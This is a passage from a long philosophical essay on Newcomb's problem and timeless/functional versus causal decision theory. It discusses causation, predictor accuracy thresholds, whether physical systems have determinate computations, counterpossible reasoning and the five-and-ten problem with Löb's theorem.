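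Nobody here rewards irrationality, and causation runs only forward. A follower of TDT would take Bet 2, because whether the past leads to Bet 2 depends on what her computation outputs when it starts from that past. Defenders of CDT can question the set-up. If Suzie is sure that determinism is true, Bet 1 can win $10 only in a situation she knows to be impossible, and it isn't obvious that CDT has to count that situation. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* tries to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate ways of specifying such problems. But a causal decision theorist who excludes combinations of past and choice that can't occur together needs a reason to keep the one in which Andy takes both boxes and his exact copy took one.

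### Control, and a number that can't change

Yudkowsky thinks the disagreement is really about control, which he describes as a relation between two parts of a larger system. A thermostat, for example, controls the temperature of a room that would otherwise go cold. It does so even if the whole house, including the thermostat, follows deterministic laws. Arguing that nothing can control the room because the whole house has only one possible future confuses the room with the house.

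Control also takes more than making something change. As Yudkowsky notes, nobody says that the ground controls an egg that breaks on it.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a fixed future leaves no room for control, but it doesn't show that Andy controls the closed box. At 8 a.m. the box will keep whatever it holds unless something disturbs it, and Andy does nothing to disturb it. If control is a relation between physical parts of the world, then Andy's copy controlled the contents by choosing at 7:30, and Andy at 8 a.m. doesn't control them. To get TDT's answer, Yudkowsky also needs the computation that both of them run, and a computation isn't a part of the world in the way that a thermostat is.

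The difficulty is clear in Gardner's version of the problem, where the million depends on whether the number on a slip of paper is prime. A number can't stop being prime, though someone might imagine money slipping in or out of an ordinary box.

Yudkowsky points out that when Gardner wanted an example of something absolutely fixed, he chose the output of a computation that tests whether a number is prime. People's decisions are fixed outputs too, but people don't conclude that they have no say in them.

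Suppose, with smaller numbers, that the predictor writes 9,973, a prime, for players it expects to take one box, and 9,991, which is 97 × 103, for the others. A player sees 9,973 and doesn't know whether it is prime. Taking both boxes wouldn't make 9,973 composite, and TDT doesn't imply that it would. In her diagram, the arrow from her computation goes to the predictor's choice of number, not to any fact of arithmetic. When she considers taking both boxes, she expects the number on the slip to be composite, as she would if she heard that another player with the same slip had taken both.

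That looks a lot like managing the news. Any difference has to come from the arrow in TDT's diagram from the agent's computation to the prediction. A carrier of the gene for abscesses would still have the gene if her computation gave a different output, but the diagram implies that the predictor would have written a different number. Lewis would call the claim about the predictor a backtracking conditional and refuse to use it.

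Yudkowsky prefers to say that choices "determine" outcomes rather than "change" them. This wording can't persuade a causal decision theorist, who will ask how a choice at 8 a.m. determines anything at 7:30 without causing it.

### What makes causation run forward?

How strong the objection is depends partly on what causation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

Bertrand Russell raised the puzzle about the two-way equations of physics that Pearl tried to answer. He wrote in 1913 that the law of causality was a relic that survives, like the monarchy, only because people wrongly suppose it does no harm. If he was right, a causal decision theorist can't use fundamental physics to support the claim that only later events depend on what Andy does. But Russell's view doesn't help one-boxers much, because they also need to distinguish effective choices from choices that are merely correlated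 with good results. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright made this point in 1979 with a letter from an insurance company, which told her that its policyholders live longer. Buying a policy isn't a way to live longer, and an equation that only relates the two facts can't explain why not. The chewing-gum problem depends on the same distinction.

In 1993 Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. They compared causation to colour, which is real enough, though people can't explain it without mentioning how things look to an observer. On their account, causation normally runs forward because people can usually bring about future events but not past ones.

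Someone who accepts their account can't argue that taking one box is useless because Andy's choice doesn't cause the contents of the box. She has to work out whether taking one box is an effective way to get a full box before she can say whether it is a cause. If it is effective, then Andy's choice causes something earlier, and causation doesn't run only forward in this case. If it isn't effective, Andy should take both boxes, but the direction of causation gives him no extra reason to do so.

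Price later drew a more radical conclusion from cases in which an agent has information from the future. According to Bourne and Caddick Bourne, he thinks that what causally depends on an act is sensitive to what the agent has reason to believe will happen, and that CDT needs revising to allow for this. They disagree, arguing that a causal decision theorist can coherently take both boxes even in these cases. *Decision and foreknowledge* also defends a version of CDT against such cases, though it reports that Lewis found them "much more problematic" than Newcomb problems. Price's account would weaken the objection considerably, but many causal decision theorists reject his account.

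James Woodward's interventionism fits CDT better. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must override whatever normally sets X, affect Y only through X, and be independent of Y's other causes. If a stranger grabs Andy's hand at 8 a.m., that meets all three conditions, and the contents of the box stay the same, so Andy's choice doesn't cause them. His state at 7 a.m. does cause them, because changing it would change what his copy chose.

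However, Andy's own decision isn't an intervention of this kind. It comes from his state at 7 a.m., which also led to the box being filled, so it fails the third condition. Woodward's account therefore gives a precise sense in which the dependence isn't causal, but it doesn't imply that Andy should deliberate as if he were the stranger, which is an assumption CDT adds.

Tim Maudlin thinks that the passage of time is a basic feature of the world, and that the laws of nature act on earlier states to produce later ones. On this view, Andy's state at 7 a.m. produces both his copy's choice and his own, and nothing that happens at 8 produces anything at 7:30. Of the accounts considered here, this is the one on which causation most clearly runs only forward, and it rules out Andy's choice producing the million. But it still allows one thing to depend on another without being produced by it. The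 product of 678 and 987 doesn't produce the display on either calculator, yet anyone betting on the displays has to take it into account. Whether Andy should treat the output of his computation the same way is a question about rational choice, which Maudlin's theory of time doesn't address.

The physicist Lee Smolin also thinks that time is fundamental, and he goes further, suggesting that the laws of physics change and that the future isn't fully settled. As with the growing block, an open future could make Andy's choice less likely to match his copy's, but this effect doesn't depend on the direction of causation.

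Forward causation alone doesn't refute one-boxing on any of these accounts. Woodward and Maudlin give good reasons to say that the dependence isn't causal. But to justify taking both boxes, a causal decision theorist also needs the principle that only causal dependence should guide a choice. That principle is a claim about rationality, and it doesn't follow from any theory of causation or time.

### Why the past seems out of reach

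That principle is attractive because the past seems settled in a way that the future doesn't. Ismael's *The Open Universe* explains this difference without supposing that the universe as a whole has a moving present. She starts from the fact that a theory of the whole universe has to describe whoever is using it. Scientists can usually ignore this because they study something other than themselves, but a computer that stores every physical fact can't, because some of those facts concern what it is about to do. If someone asks it whether its next answer will be "no", it can't reply truthfully, though any other computer could.

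Ismael calls this interference. It is negative when making a prediction tends to falsify it, as when someone has to tell a device which way a switch will go and the device then sets it the other way. It is positive when the prediction helps make itself true, as when an influential analyst forecasts a rise in a share price and investors respond by buying. An agent's beliefs about her own future acts can interfere positively. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce holds that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions. This makes sense if deciding to do something is enough to make it true that one will do it.

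The rest of Ismael's explanation comes from thermodynamics. The universe began in a state of very low entropy (roughly, a highly ordered one), so the present is full of records of the past. Tracks in the snow show which way a skier went, but nothing on a fresh slope shows which way the next one will go. An agent can therefore know a lot about the past that doesn't depend on what she is about to decide. Her knowledge of the future is unstable, because what she should expect changes each time she changes her mind. Ismael thinks this instability makes the future open for the agent.

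So treating the past as fixed is an excellent habit for us. Newcomb's problem is an unusual exception. The contents of the closed box were set in the past, but Andy has no record of them that is independent of his decision. As he leans towards taking only that box, he should become more confident that it is full, and as he leans towards taking both, he should become less confident. His knowledge of this past event is unstable in the same way as his knowledge of the future.

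Ismael's argument is about what an agent can know, though, and a causal decision theorist can agree that Andy's estimate goes up and down while the money stays where it is. Her account does explain why people feel so strongly that the past is beyond their control. If that feeling comes from having reliable records, it is weaker evidence about a case without them.

### Predictability and the 50.05% threshold

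A predictor's accuracy doesn't depend on which way causation runs. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead, and causation runs forward there too. But if some choices are partly a matter of chance, even perfect knowledge of their causes wouldn't make a predictor perfect.

Let q be the probability that the prediction is right, whichever choice the player makes. If she goes by what depends on her choice, the expected payoffs are:

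One box: q × $1,000,000

Both boxes: (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking one box is better when the first is larger. Dividing both by a million gives

q > (1 − q) + 0.001

so 2q must be more than 1.001, and q must be more than 0.5005, or 50.05%. Lewis had the same condition in a more general form. In his version, the million must be more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing by at least 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

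Lewis's version also covers predictors that judge some players better than others. If a predictor is right about 60% of one-boxers and 41% of two-boxers, the million is there for 60% of one-boxers and 59% of two-boxers. The difference is 0.01, so taking one box is better. A predictor that always fills the box is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer. The difference is then zero, so everyone should take both boxes.

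The threshold is so low only because the prizes are so unequal. If the open box held $500,000, the threshold would be 75%.

It also agrees with the figure of one in a thousand for r, the probability that the prediction matches Andy's choice because both come from the same computation. Suppose that without such a link, the prediction is right half the time by luck. Then q = r + (1 − r)/2, and when r is 0.001, q is 0.5005.

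It matters where chance enters. A random event while Andy is thinking can make him disagree with his copy, which lowers q, and below 50.05% he should take both boxes. But suppose the chance comes afterwards, so that Andy reaches the same conclusion as his copy and then his hand slips 30% of the time and he makes the other choice. The experimenters fill the box according to what his copy concluded. The expected payoffs are:

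Computation outputs "one box": 0.7 × $1,000,000 + 0.3 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,300

Computation outputs "both": 0.7 × $1,000 + 0.3 × $0 = $700

The prediction is right about his final choice only 70% of the time, yet the output "one box" is better by $999,600. If his hand slipped half the time, the prediction would be no better than a coin toss at matching his final choice, and the advantage would be $1,000,000. For a follower of TDT, the threshold applies to how well the prediction matches the output of her computation. Someone who looked only at the correlation between the final choice and the contents would find none when the hand slips half the time, and would see no reason to aim for one box.

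*Cheating Death in Damascus* discusses a problem in which Death has predicted which of two cities a man will go to and is waiting for him there. In a variant due to Arif Ahmed, the man can pay a small fee to choose by tossing a coin that Death can't predict. The coin gives him an even chance of surviving, while choosing for himself makes him almost certain to die. But a follower of CDT who thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city calculates that he already has an even chance wherever he goes, so he won't pay for the coin. The paper concludes that CDT's dependency hypotheses are "systematically impoverished" because they leave out how the prediction depends on the way he decides.

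### Controlling the past

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people can control events they can't causally affect, including some in the past. Causal decision theorists find this conclusion absurd.

Carlsmith's main example is a deterministic AI that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy it and put the copy in an identical room far away. Each can either send $1,000,000 to the other or keep $1,000 for itself. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Lewis had already argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that such a dilemma amounts to two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. Lewis thought that each should betray the other. In Carlsmith's version, a follower of CDT who thinks there is a 1% chance that the copy will send the million values keeping the $1,000 at $11,000 and sending the million at $10,000. Carlsmith objects that nobody in this position should expect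 only $10,000 from sending, because if the AI sends the million, its copy does too, and the AI receives $1,000,000.

He illustrates the connection by giving each room a whiteboard. If the AI wants some words to appear on the distant whiteboard, it only has to write them on the one in its own room. This always works, even though no signal passes between the rooms.

For the argument about the past, suppose the authorities made the copy on Monday and the AI chooses on Friday. On Monday there was already a fact about which choice the AI's state would lead to, given Friday's inputs. Whatever the AI chooses on Friday, it will always have been true that Monday's state would lead to that choice. Someone could confirm this by running a backup locked away since Monday. Carlsmith thinks the AI decides what was true all along without changing anything about Monday, and that this is also the most anyone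 in a deterministic world can do about the future.

A causal decision theorist can answer that the two cases differ because the AI's choice causes later events but not earlier ones. This is correct, but he can't also object that the past is fixed, because in a deterministic world the future is fixed too, so his whole case has to rest on causation. Carlsmith's example makes that awkward, because an agent that counts only what it causes gets $1,000 when it could have had $1 million, and the example has no predictor who set out to reward irrationality.

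Carlsmith finds his conclusion deeply strange. Nate Soares, who co-developed functional decision theory, replied that most of the strangeness comes from taking "you" to mean a single physical copy. He thinks that if two copies are in the same state and receive the same inputs, nothing makes one of them the real you rather than the other. On his view, both bodies move when you act, and neither moves the other at a distance.

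On this view, causation doesn't have to run backwards. Each run of a computation affects only later events, but an early run can affect events that happen before a later run. The copy at 7:30 affects the box at 7:45, and Andy finds the result at 8 a.m. Soares infers from this that a computation can't control anything that happened before its earliest run. If a volcano erupted before anybody had reasoned about Andy's choice, Andy has no influence over the eruption in any sense.

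Soares also distinguishes a person from the procedure she uses to make a simple decision. A predictor may foresee that she will take one box by following only the part of her reasoning that settles that choice, without knowing what she would draw on a whiteboard. He therefore denies that he, with all his memories and quirks, controls the past. He says his decision procedure does, but only in the sense that it also ran earlier, in the predictor's reasoning. Similarly, if two people do the same simple calculation and get the same answer, the calculation governs both their choices, but neither person controls the other.

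Carlsmith thought this was coherent but still found it strange, because he identifies with his whole self and not with a procedure that a stranger light-years away might share. They agreed that their disagreement was partly about how best to use the word "you".

The choice of words does matter to the objection, though. A causal decision theorist can accept every arrow in Soares's account and still say that he is the man in the room at 8 a.m., who can affect only what happens after 8. Soares can reply that the man's decision is the output of a procedure that also ran at 7:30, and that it makes no sense to imagine one run going differently from the other. This is hard to deny for an exact copy, but for a predictor that takes short cuts, the reply depends on whether its reasoning and the man's count as two runs of the same procedure.

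## Is there a fact about which computation an agent is running?

TDT's answer to Newcomb's problem depends on Andy and his copy running the same computation, which seems obvious if the copy is exact. *Cheating Death in Damascus* similarly assumes that two players who reason alike run the same algorithm, and it argues that a player who controls her own algorithm also controls her twin's, "because those are the same algorithm". But physics describes voltages and atoms, and it has no term for a computation. Two people could agree on every physical fact about a pair of machines and still disagree about what the machines compute.

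Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what sort of thing a computation is. An agent can use their theory without taking one either, but she needs a position on which machines run her computation, because that determines where the arrows go in her diagram.

### One machine, many descriptions

The calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune both multiply 678 by 987, but they might use different steps. The one in Mongolia might multiply 678 by 7, by 80 and by 900, then add the results, while the one on Neptune might add up 987 copies of 678. They run the same computation if the right description is "multiply", but different computations if the right description includes the steps. These descriptions are all true, and so is a vaguer one, that each machine shows an even number whenever someone types in at least one even number.

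The bets on the two screens concern only the answers, so it is easy to see which description matters. It is harder with people. In his discussion of the gum problem, Yudkowsky imagines two carriers of the gene, Mary and Norman. Mary works out whether Mary should chew gum, and Norman works out whether Norman should, which are strictly speaking different questions. Yudkowsky treats them as one computation "on the appropriate level of abstraction", since they become the same question if each person says "I" instead of a name. He also writes as if a person's physical makeup settles which computation she runs, but he gives no rule for finding the appropriate level.

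The choice of level can change the recommendation. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. He values existing, even miserably, and has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, TDT's successor. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might never have been born. Schwarz concludes that FDT recommends having children.

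This follows only if father and son run the same computation. FDT takes an agent's beliefs and observations as inputs, and the father's were surely different from the son's. A defender of FDT can therefore avoid the conclusion by describing the computation in enough detail to distinguish the two men. But she then has to explain why such a detailed description doesn't also distinguish Mary from Norman.

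### Does a rock compute?

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that almost anything runs almost any program. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B. A rock's exact physical state changes slightly each second, because its atoms move and its temperature drifts, so over four seconds it passes through four physical states, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If we define A as "state 1 or state 3" and B as "state 2 or state 4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the program requires. The same method works for any finite sequence of steps, at least for programs that take no input.

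John Searle reached a similar conclusion a few years later. He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He inferred that computation is not part of a system's physics, and that a system computes something only relative to a person who interprets it that way.

If Putnam and Searle are right, there is no fact about which arrows belong in the diagram of Andy's game. The wall of his room would run his computation just as his copy does, so the diagram should also have an arrow from the node to the wall. Under a different set of labels, the copy would run some other program, and the diagram should have no arrow from the node to the copy.

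David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that Putnam's labels describe only what the rock happened to do, whereas a program also specifies what would happen from states the machine never enters. The calculator would still have shown the correct product if someone had typed 988 instead of 987. But if someone had warmed the rock slightly, it would have entered a physical state with no label, and nothing would have made the next state count as B.

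Chalmers realised that this wasn't quite enough, because a rock with a built-in clock and a dial could still pass the test for simple programs. So he also required the separate parts of a complex program to correspond to separate parts of the machine, and those parts to affect one another as the program specifies. On this account, everything still runs some trivial computation and most machines run several, but the chance that a wall has the causal structure of a word processor like WordStar is negligible.

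His reply is convincing against rocks and walls, and TDT can use it, but TDT then depends on physical causation. What the parts of a machine do to one another, and what they would have done in other states, are causal facts. If those facts determine what Andy's computer computes, they also help determine where the arrows from his computation node go. A follower of TDT therefore can't think she has replaced causation, since without it neither Andy nor his copy would be computing anything.

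Defenders of TDT and of causal decision theory (CDT) can both accept Chalmers's account and still disagree about how an agent should treat two matching calculators. The causes in his account are all inside one calculator or the other, and nothing passes between Mongolia and Neptune. The calculators match because their internal causes follow the same pattern, much as two bridges with the same design sag in the same way under the same load. Under TDT an agent must take such a match into account, while under CDT she should ignore it unless her act causes something.

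### The foreign calculator

The philosopher Will MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He was writing about FDT, but TDT faces the same objection.

MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means "negative" in the foreign country, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. If the sign means "positive" there, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. He thinks there are just two physical processes, and that whether they run the same algorithm is a matter of interpretation.

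He applies this to a predictor that simulates the player. If we interpret the simulation's outputs one way, it ran her algorithm and she should take one box, but if we interpret them another way, it ran a different algorithm and she should take both.

A commenter replied that the two calculators only need to be isomorphic, meaning that each output of one corresponds to exactly one output of the other. If the simulation answers in French, the player can compare the pair "one box" and "une boîte" with the pair "two boxes" and "deux boîtes". Any differences between her and the simulation in weight, speed or power consumption don't affect what goes into the box.

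The bets on the calculators support this reply. Suppose the machine on Neptune is the foreign one. An observer who has inspected both machines will expect it to show −669186 if the one in Mongolia shows 669186. She will accept and refuse the same bets as before, with a minus sign added, and she doesn't need to know what the sign means on Neptune. In her diagram, the arrow to Neptune's screen includes a rule that adds the sign. Likewise, the experimenters fill the box after a particular physical event in the copy's computer, and renaming that event doesn't change what is in the box.

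MacAskill's second worry is that a good account of physical computation might imply too many computations. Most accounts rely on a mapping from physical states to computational ones, and there can be many such mappings. If some process in the US economy were isomorphic to the player's algorithm, she would have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different output, though the economy seems irrelevant to a choice about boxes.

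Chalmers's conditions exclude a match that somebody reads into the economy afterwards. If the match were real, and prices reliably rose whenever the agent's kind of reasoning led to taking one box, it is less obvious that she should ignore it, because she could learn something about prices by finishing her deliberation. Still, the AI researcher Abram Demski, in his comments on MacAskill's critique, agreed that a successful account shouldn't imply that copies of an algorithm are all over the place, and he called this one of the main obstacles to developing such an account.

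Demski also thinks he needs facts about computation for other reasons. He suspects that whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations are occurring in it, and someone who denies there are facts about computation can't say this. That makes MacAskill's view harder to accept for people who think minds are computations, though it wouldn't have troubled Searle, who denied that they are.

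### A link in the agent's own beliefs

Another reply, from Demski, doesn't require a physical fact. Two people with different information can give different odds of rain, and many decision theorists are content for each to act on her own odds. Demski suggested that what would happen if a computation had a different output might be subjective in the same way. Andy would then only need to believe that his copy's choice would change with his. Demski admitted that this makes a theory's advice indeterminate in another respect, and that more indeterminacy is worse.

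The suggestion fits Yudkowsky's view that the computation node represents somebody's uncertainty. But it could turn TDT into EDT, which also relies on the agent's beliefs about which things are correlated. If a link is only an expectation that two things will match, then a woman who expects gum-chewers to carry the gene has a link between her chewing and her genes. She will avoid gum, and TDT will no longer do better than EDT in the case that was supposed to show its advantage.

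The technical work Demski described had run into this difficulty. Researchers had developed logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Demski reported that they had so far derived only an "evidential conditional" from it. An agent using this conditional acts as FDT recommends in some problems but not all.

An agent can rely on her own beliefs without following EDT. A follower of CDT acts on her beliefs about what causes what, and she chews gum because she distinguishes causes from correlations. A follower of TDT could believe that the prediction depends on her output, while her gene is merely correlated with it. But what would make this distinction correct? Researchers can test a causal belief about gum by giving gum to randomly chosen people, but nobody can test a belief about computations by giving the same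 computation a different output.

Demski doubts that causal beliefs are so much easier to get right. He imagines a robot that plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself, which always makes the same move it does. It would surely be easier for the robot to conclude that it controls the other player than to work out that they run on separate computers with no causal connection. Demski accepts that a robot that reached TDT's diagram this way would have done so by accident and not on principle.

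The robot could learn more by letting a coin decide its moves, provided the simulation had a separate coin. The moves would then match only half the time, which would show that the earlier matches came from shared reasoning and not from a signal between the computers. The robot's belief could also then be right or wrong about how each machine produces its moves, which is the kind of fact Chalmers's account uses. A follower of TDT who wants to keep chewing gum seems to need such facts, so she can't rely only on her own beliefs.

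### Rooms of different colours

Unlike the exact copies discussed so far, Yudkowsky's simulated Andys are in rooms of different colours. Whether his room is red or blue, each Andy notices the colour, feels that it ought to matter somehow, and takes one box anyway. If the wall colour counts as an input, the Andys are running different computations. But the colour makes no difference to the result, so the predictor can leave it out and treat them as running the same computation. The predictor couldn't safely do this if Andy knew which colour marked the real room, because he might then reason differently when he saw it.

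The example suggests a rule for choosing the level of description: ignore whatever wouldn't have changed the output. The rule isn't arbitrary, because how Andy would have responded to other walls is a causal fact about him. The method breaks down when Andy is so undecided that disturbing a few neurons could change his choice. Yudkowsky considers such a case, in which 70% of the simulations choose one option and 30% the other, but doubts that many people are like this. He remarks that a philosopher who argues at length that tiny disturbances make prediction impossible probably has strong enough opinions to be easy to predict.

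A predictor also doesn't have to go through the same steps as Andy. Yudkowsky writes, "A fast computation may faithfully simulate a slow computation." Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time gives 5050, as does Gauss's shortcut, so under Yudkowsky's rule of provable agreement one node can represent both methods.

This rule needs a restriction. A card with "5050" printed on it also agrees with the classmate, and anyone who has done the sum can prove it. If the teacher had asked for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 200, Gauss's method and the classmate's would both have given 20,100, but the card would still have read 5050. So it seems that a predictor should get an arrow from Andy's node only if it agrees with him across a range of possible questions, not just on the one he faces.

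MacAskill points out that many predictors would fail any such test. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor bases its prediction only on where the player comes from. Its method doesn't resemble the player's reasoning. He argues that FDT would therefore recommend taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the appeal of taking one box was supposed to be a reason to adopt FDT.

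Several commenters were happy to take both boxes in this case, since a Scot who does so is still Scottish and still finds the million. Demski thought the player's reasoning might be weakly linked to that of other Scots. Perhaps 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it shaped how they and the player think about such choices. If the player had reasoned differently, those Scots might have too, but perhaps too few of them to affect what the predictor expects of Scots.

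Predictors can range from one that simulates the agent exactly to one that only glances at a passport, with many in between. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change somewhere in this range should switch the right choice from one box to two. Commenters replied that such switches are common. For example, if one of two hotels slowly raises its price, a traveller will at some point choose the other. This reply is fair if dependence comes in degrees, as prices do. But if two systems either run the same computation or don't, MacAskill can still ask what happens at the boundary.

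### How much similarity is enough?

A one-shot prisoner's dilemma shows what an agent would do with a degree of dependence. The player's payoffs are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| She defects | 3 | 1 |

Let r now be the probability that the other player's move matches hers, whichever move she makes. If she treats r as dependence, so that a different move by her would have come with a different move by the other player, her expected payoffs are:

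Cooperate: r × 2 + (1 − r) × 0 = 2r

Defect: r × 1 + (1 − r) × 3 = 3 − 2r

Cooperating is better when 2r > 3 − 2r, that is, when r is more than 0.75. At r = 0.8, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. At r = 0.7, these values are reversed. A follower of CDT instead uses a fixed probability p that the other player will cooperate. She values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, so she defects however alike the two players are.

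The threshold depends on the prizes. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version in which each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. The same calculation then gives a threshold of 50.05%, as in Newcomb's problem.

Instead of a degree of dependence, the player might have doubts about whether the other player runs her computation at all. Yudkowsky represents this kind of doubt with an extra variable that switches between the possibilities. Let s be the probability that the other player runs her computation, and suppose that otherwise he cooperates with probability c whatever she does. Then:

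Cooperate: s × 2 + (1 − s) × 2c

Defect: s × 1 + (1 − s) × (2c + 1)

The first exceeds the second by 2s − 1, so she should cooperate if s is more than 0.5, whatever c is. This agrees with the earlier threshold. If c is 0.5, a player who doesn't run her computation matches her half the time by luck, so when s is also 0.5, the total chance of a match is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

The rate at which similar players have matched in the past can't be enough to fix r, although it is the obvious physical fact to use. Suppose that players cooperate in 90% of games and that pairs of players match in 82%, which is above 0.75. Independent choices would produce the same match rate (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Two explanations of this record follow.

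In the first case, each player has a separate habit of cooperating 90% of the time, so neither player's choice affects the other's. Cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so each should defect.

In the second, both players run the same reasoning, which concludes "cooperate", and each then has a separate 10% chance of slipping and making the other move. Under TDT, she compares the possible conclusions of that reasoning:

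Reasoning concludes "cooperate": 0.81 × 2 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.09 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.9

Reasoning concludes "defect": 0.01 × 2 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.09 × 3 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.1

Now she should cooperate. She can't learn which explanation is true from any record of moves in this one game, however long, because both predict the same record.

An experimenter could distinguish players who share their reasoning from players with separate habits by changing the payoffs. If she gradually raised the reward for defecting alone, players who share their reasoning should tend to switch from cooperating to defecting at the same point, while players with separate habits might switch at different points or keep cooperating nine times in ten. The results would be physical facts about how each player responds and good evidence of a link.

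They still wouldn't yield a single value of r. Suppose two programs make the same move for 95 of 100 different sets of payoffs, but for only 6 of the 10 sets that most resemble the present game. An agent who estimates r from all 100 sets gets 0.95 and cooperates, while one who uses only the closest 10 gets 0.6 and defects. The physics of the two programs determines whether they make the same move for each set, but not which sets should count. If the programs are exact copies, they agree on every set, so the choice of sets doesn't affect r.

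## How can an agent suppose that its procedure gives an output it does not give?

A computation has exactly one output. If Andy's computation outputs "take one box", it is logically impossible for it to output "take both". So when he asks what he would get by taking both boxes, he is asking what would follow from something impossible. Philosophers call an answer to such a question a *counterpossible*. TDT needs one for every option the agent does not take.

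Some counterpossibles seem to make sense. Soares and Fallenstein give an example in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. Most experts believe that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check (that is, that P is not equal to NP), but nobody has proved it. If the experts were wrong, the codes that protect internet traffic would be at risk. This conditional would still seem true after someone proved the experts right.

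Standard logic can't explain why supposing a false output should lead to one conclusion rather than another. Under its *principle of explosion*, anything follows from a contradiction. If Andy's computation in fact outputs "take one box", then supposing that it outputs "take both" implies that he leaves with $1,000, and just as validly that he leaves with a billion. To compare its options, an agent needs some way to accept the first conclusion and reject the second.

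### Worlds the agent hasn't ruled out

Yudkowsky holds that when a follower of CDT imagines taking both boxes and finding the closed one full, he can know this is impossible before he knows what he will choose, because his copy must choose the same. Under TDT, Andy can't tell which of the worlds he is comparing is impossible until he finishes deliberating.

This kind of reasoning is common in mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians are comfortable working out what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction.

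Suppose Andy can predict his own choice because he knows that he follows TDT and that followers of TDT take one box. He has then ruled out the world in which he takes both. If he may imagine only worlds he hasn't ruled out, he has no alternative to compare, and he takes one box because it is the only option left.

That does no harm here, but the same rule would make him take both boxes if he had started out certain that he would, and he would turn out to be right. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this problem for EDT, crediting the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. A follower of EDT who is certain she will take both boxes can't calculate the probability of anything given that she takes one, so she takes both. This means that whoever sets her initial beliefs can make her do anything.

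TDT's formula avoids this problem because the agent sets the computation node regardless of what she believes about its value. But then she may be imagining a world she knows to be impossible, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about CDT. TDT's advantage is then only that the computation gives the same wrong answer everywhere in her impossible world, whereas it gives two different answers in the causal theorist's. The causal theorist can reply that his impossible world at least doesn't change where the money is.

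### Five dollars or ten

An agent that reasons about its own code may rule out an option without outside help. The standard example is the *five-and-ten problem*, in which a program must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The program wants as much money as possible, knows its own code, and knows that it gets whichever bill it takes, so one would expect it to take the $10.

Suppose the program trusts only proofs. It works in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also describe how programs behave. Its code gives it this rule:

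*Look for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x is greater than y. If there is one, take $5. Otherwise take $10.*

The rule looks safe, and even biased towards the right answer, because the program takes $10 unless it can prove that $5 is better. We will assume it can check every possible proof, though a program with a long but finite search has the same trouble. Now consider this statement, S:

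*If the program takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0.*

The argument goes as follows.

1. Suppose there is a proof of S.
2. The program finds it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the program takes $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take $10, so the second half of S is true as well. In ordinary logic, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false.
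5. So if there is a proof of S, then S is true.

So far this shows that a proof of S would be self-fulfilling, but not that one exists. The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that fills this gap. It says that if one can prove in Peano arithmetic that "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", then one can prove S itself. The five steps use only the program's code and the payoffs, so one can carry them out in Peano arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof. The program finds it and takes $5.

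Löb's theorem says that a system of axioms can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" only when it can prove S itself. This is surprising, because one might expect a trustworthy system to prove this for every statement, including those it can't prove. The argument resembles the liar paradox. It uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L has a proof, then S is true". Suppose L has a proof. Then one can also prove that L has a proof, by exhibiting it, and the two together give a proof of S. So if L has a proof, S has a proof. We are assuming that if S has a proof, S is true, so if L has a proof, S is true. This is what L states, so we have proved L. Since L has a proof, S follows.

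Everything the program proves is true. "If the program takes $10, it gets $0" is true because the program never takes $10, and "if the program takes $10, it gets a million dollars" is true for the same reason. The program's rule is mistaken because it treats this kind of "if" as information about what the program would get by taking the $10. The proof that the program won't take the $10 also helps stop it from doing so, as in Ismael's cases of positive interference, where a prediction helps make itself true.

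### Learning a choice and supposing it

In 2009 the AI researcher Gary Drescher described a simpler case that doesn't need Löb's theorem. An agent has several numbered actions, each worth its own number. It works out that action 7 is worth 7. Then it considers action 6 and reasons, "Suppose I choose 6. I always choose the best action, and I already know of one worth 7. So 6 must be worth at least 7." The inference is valid, but its conclusion is false because action 6 is worth only 6.

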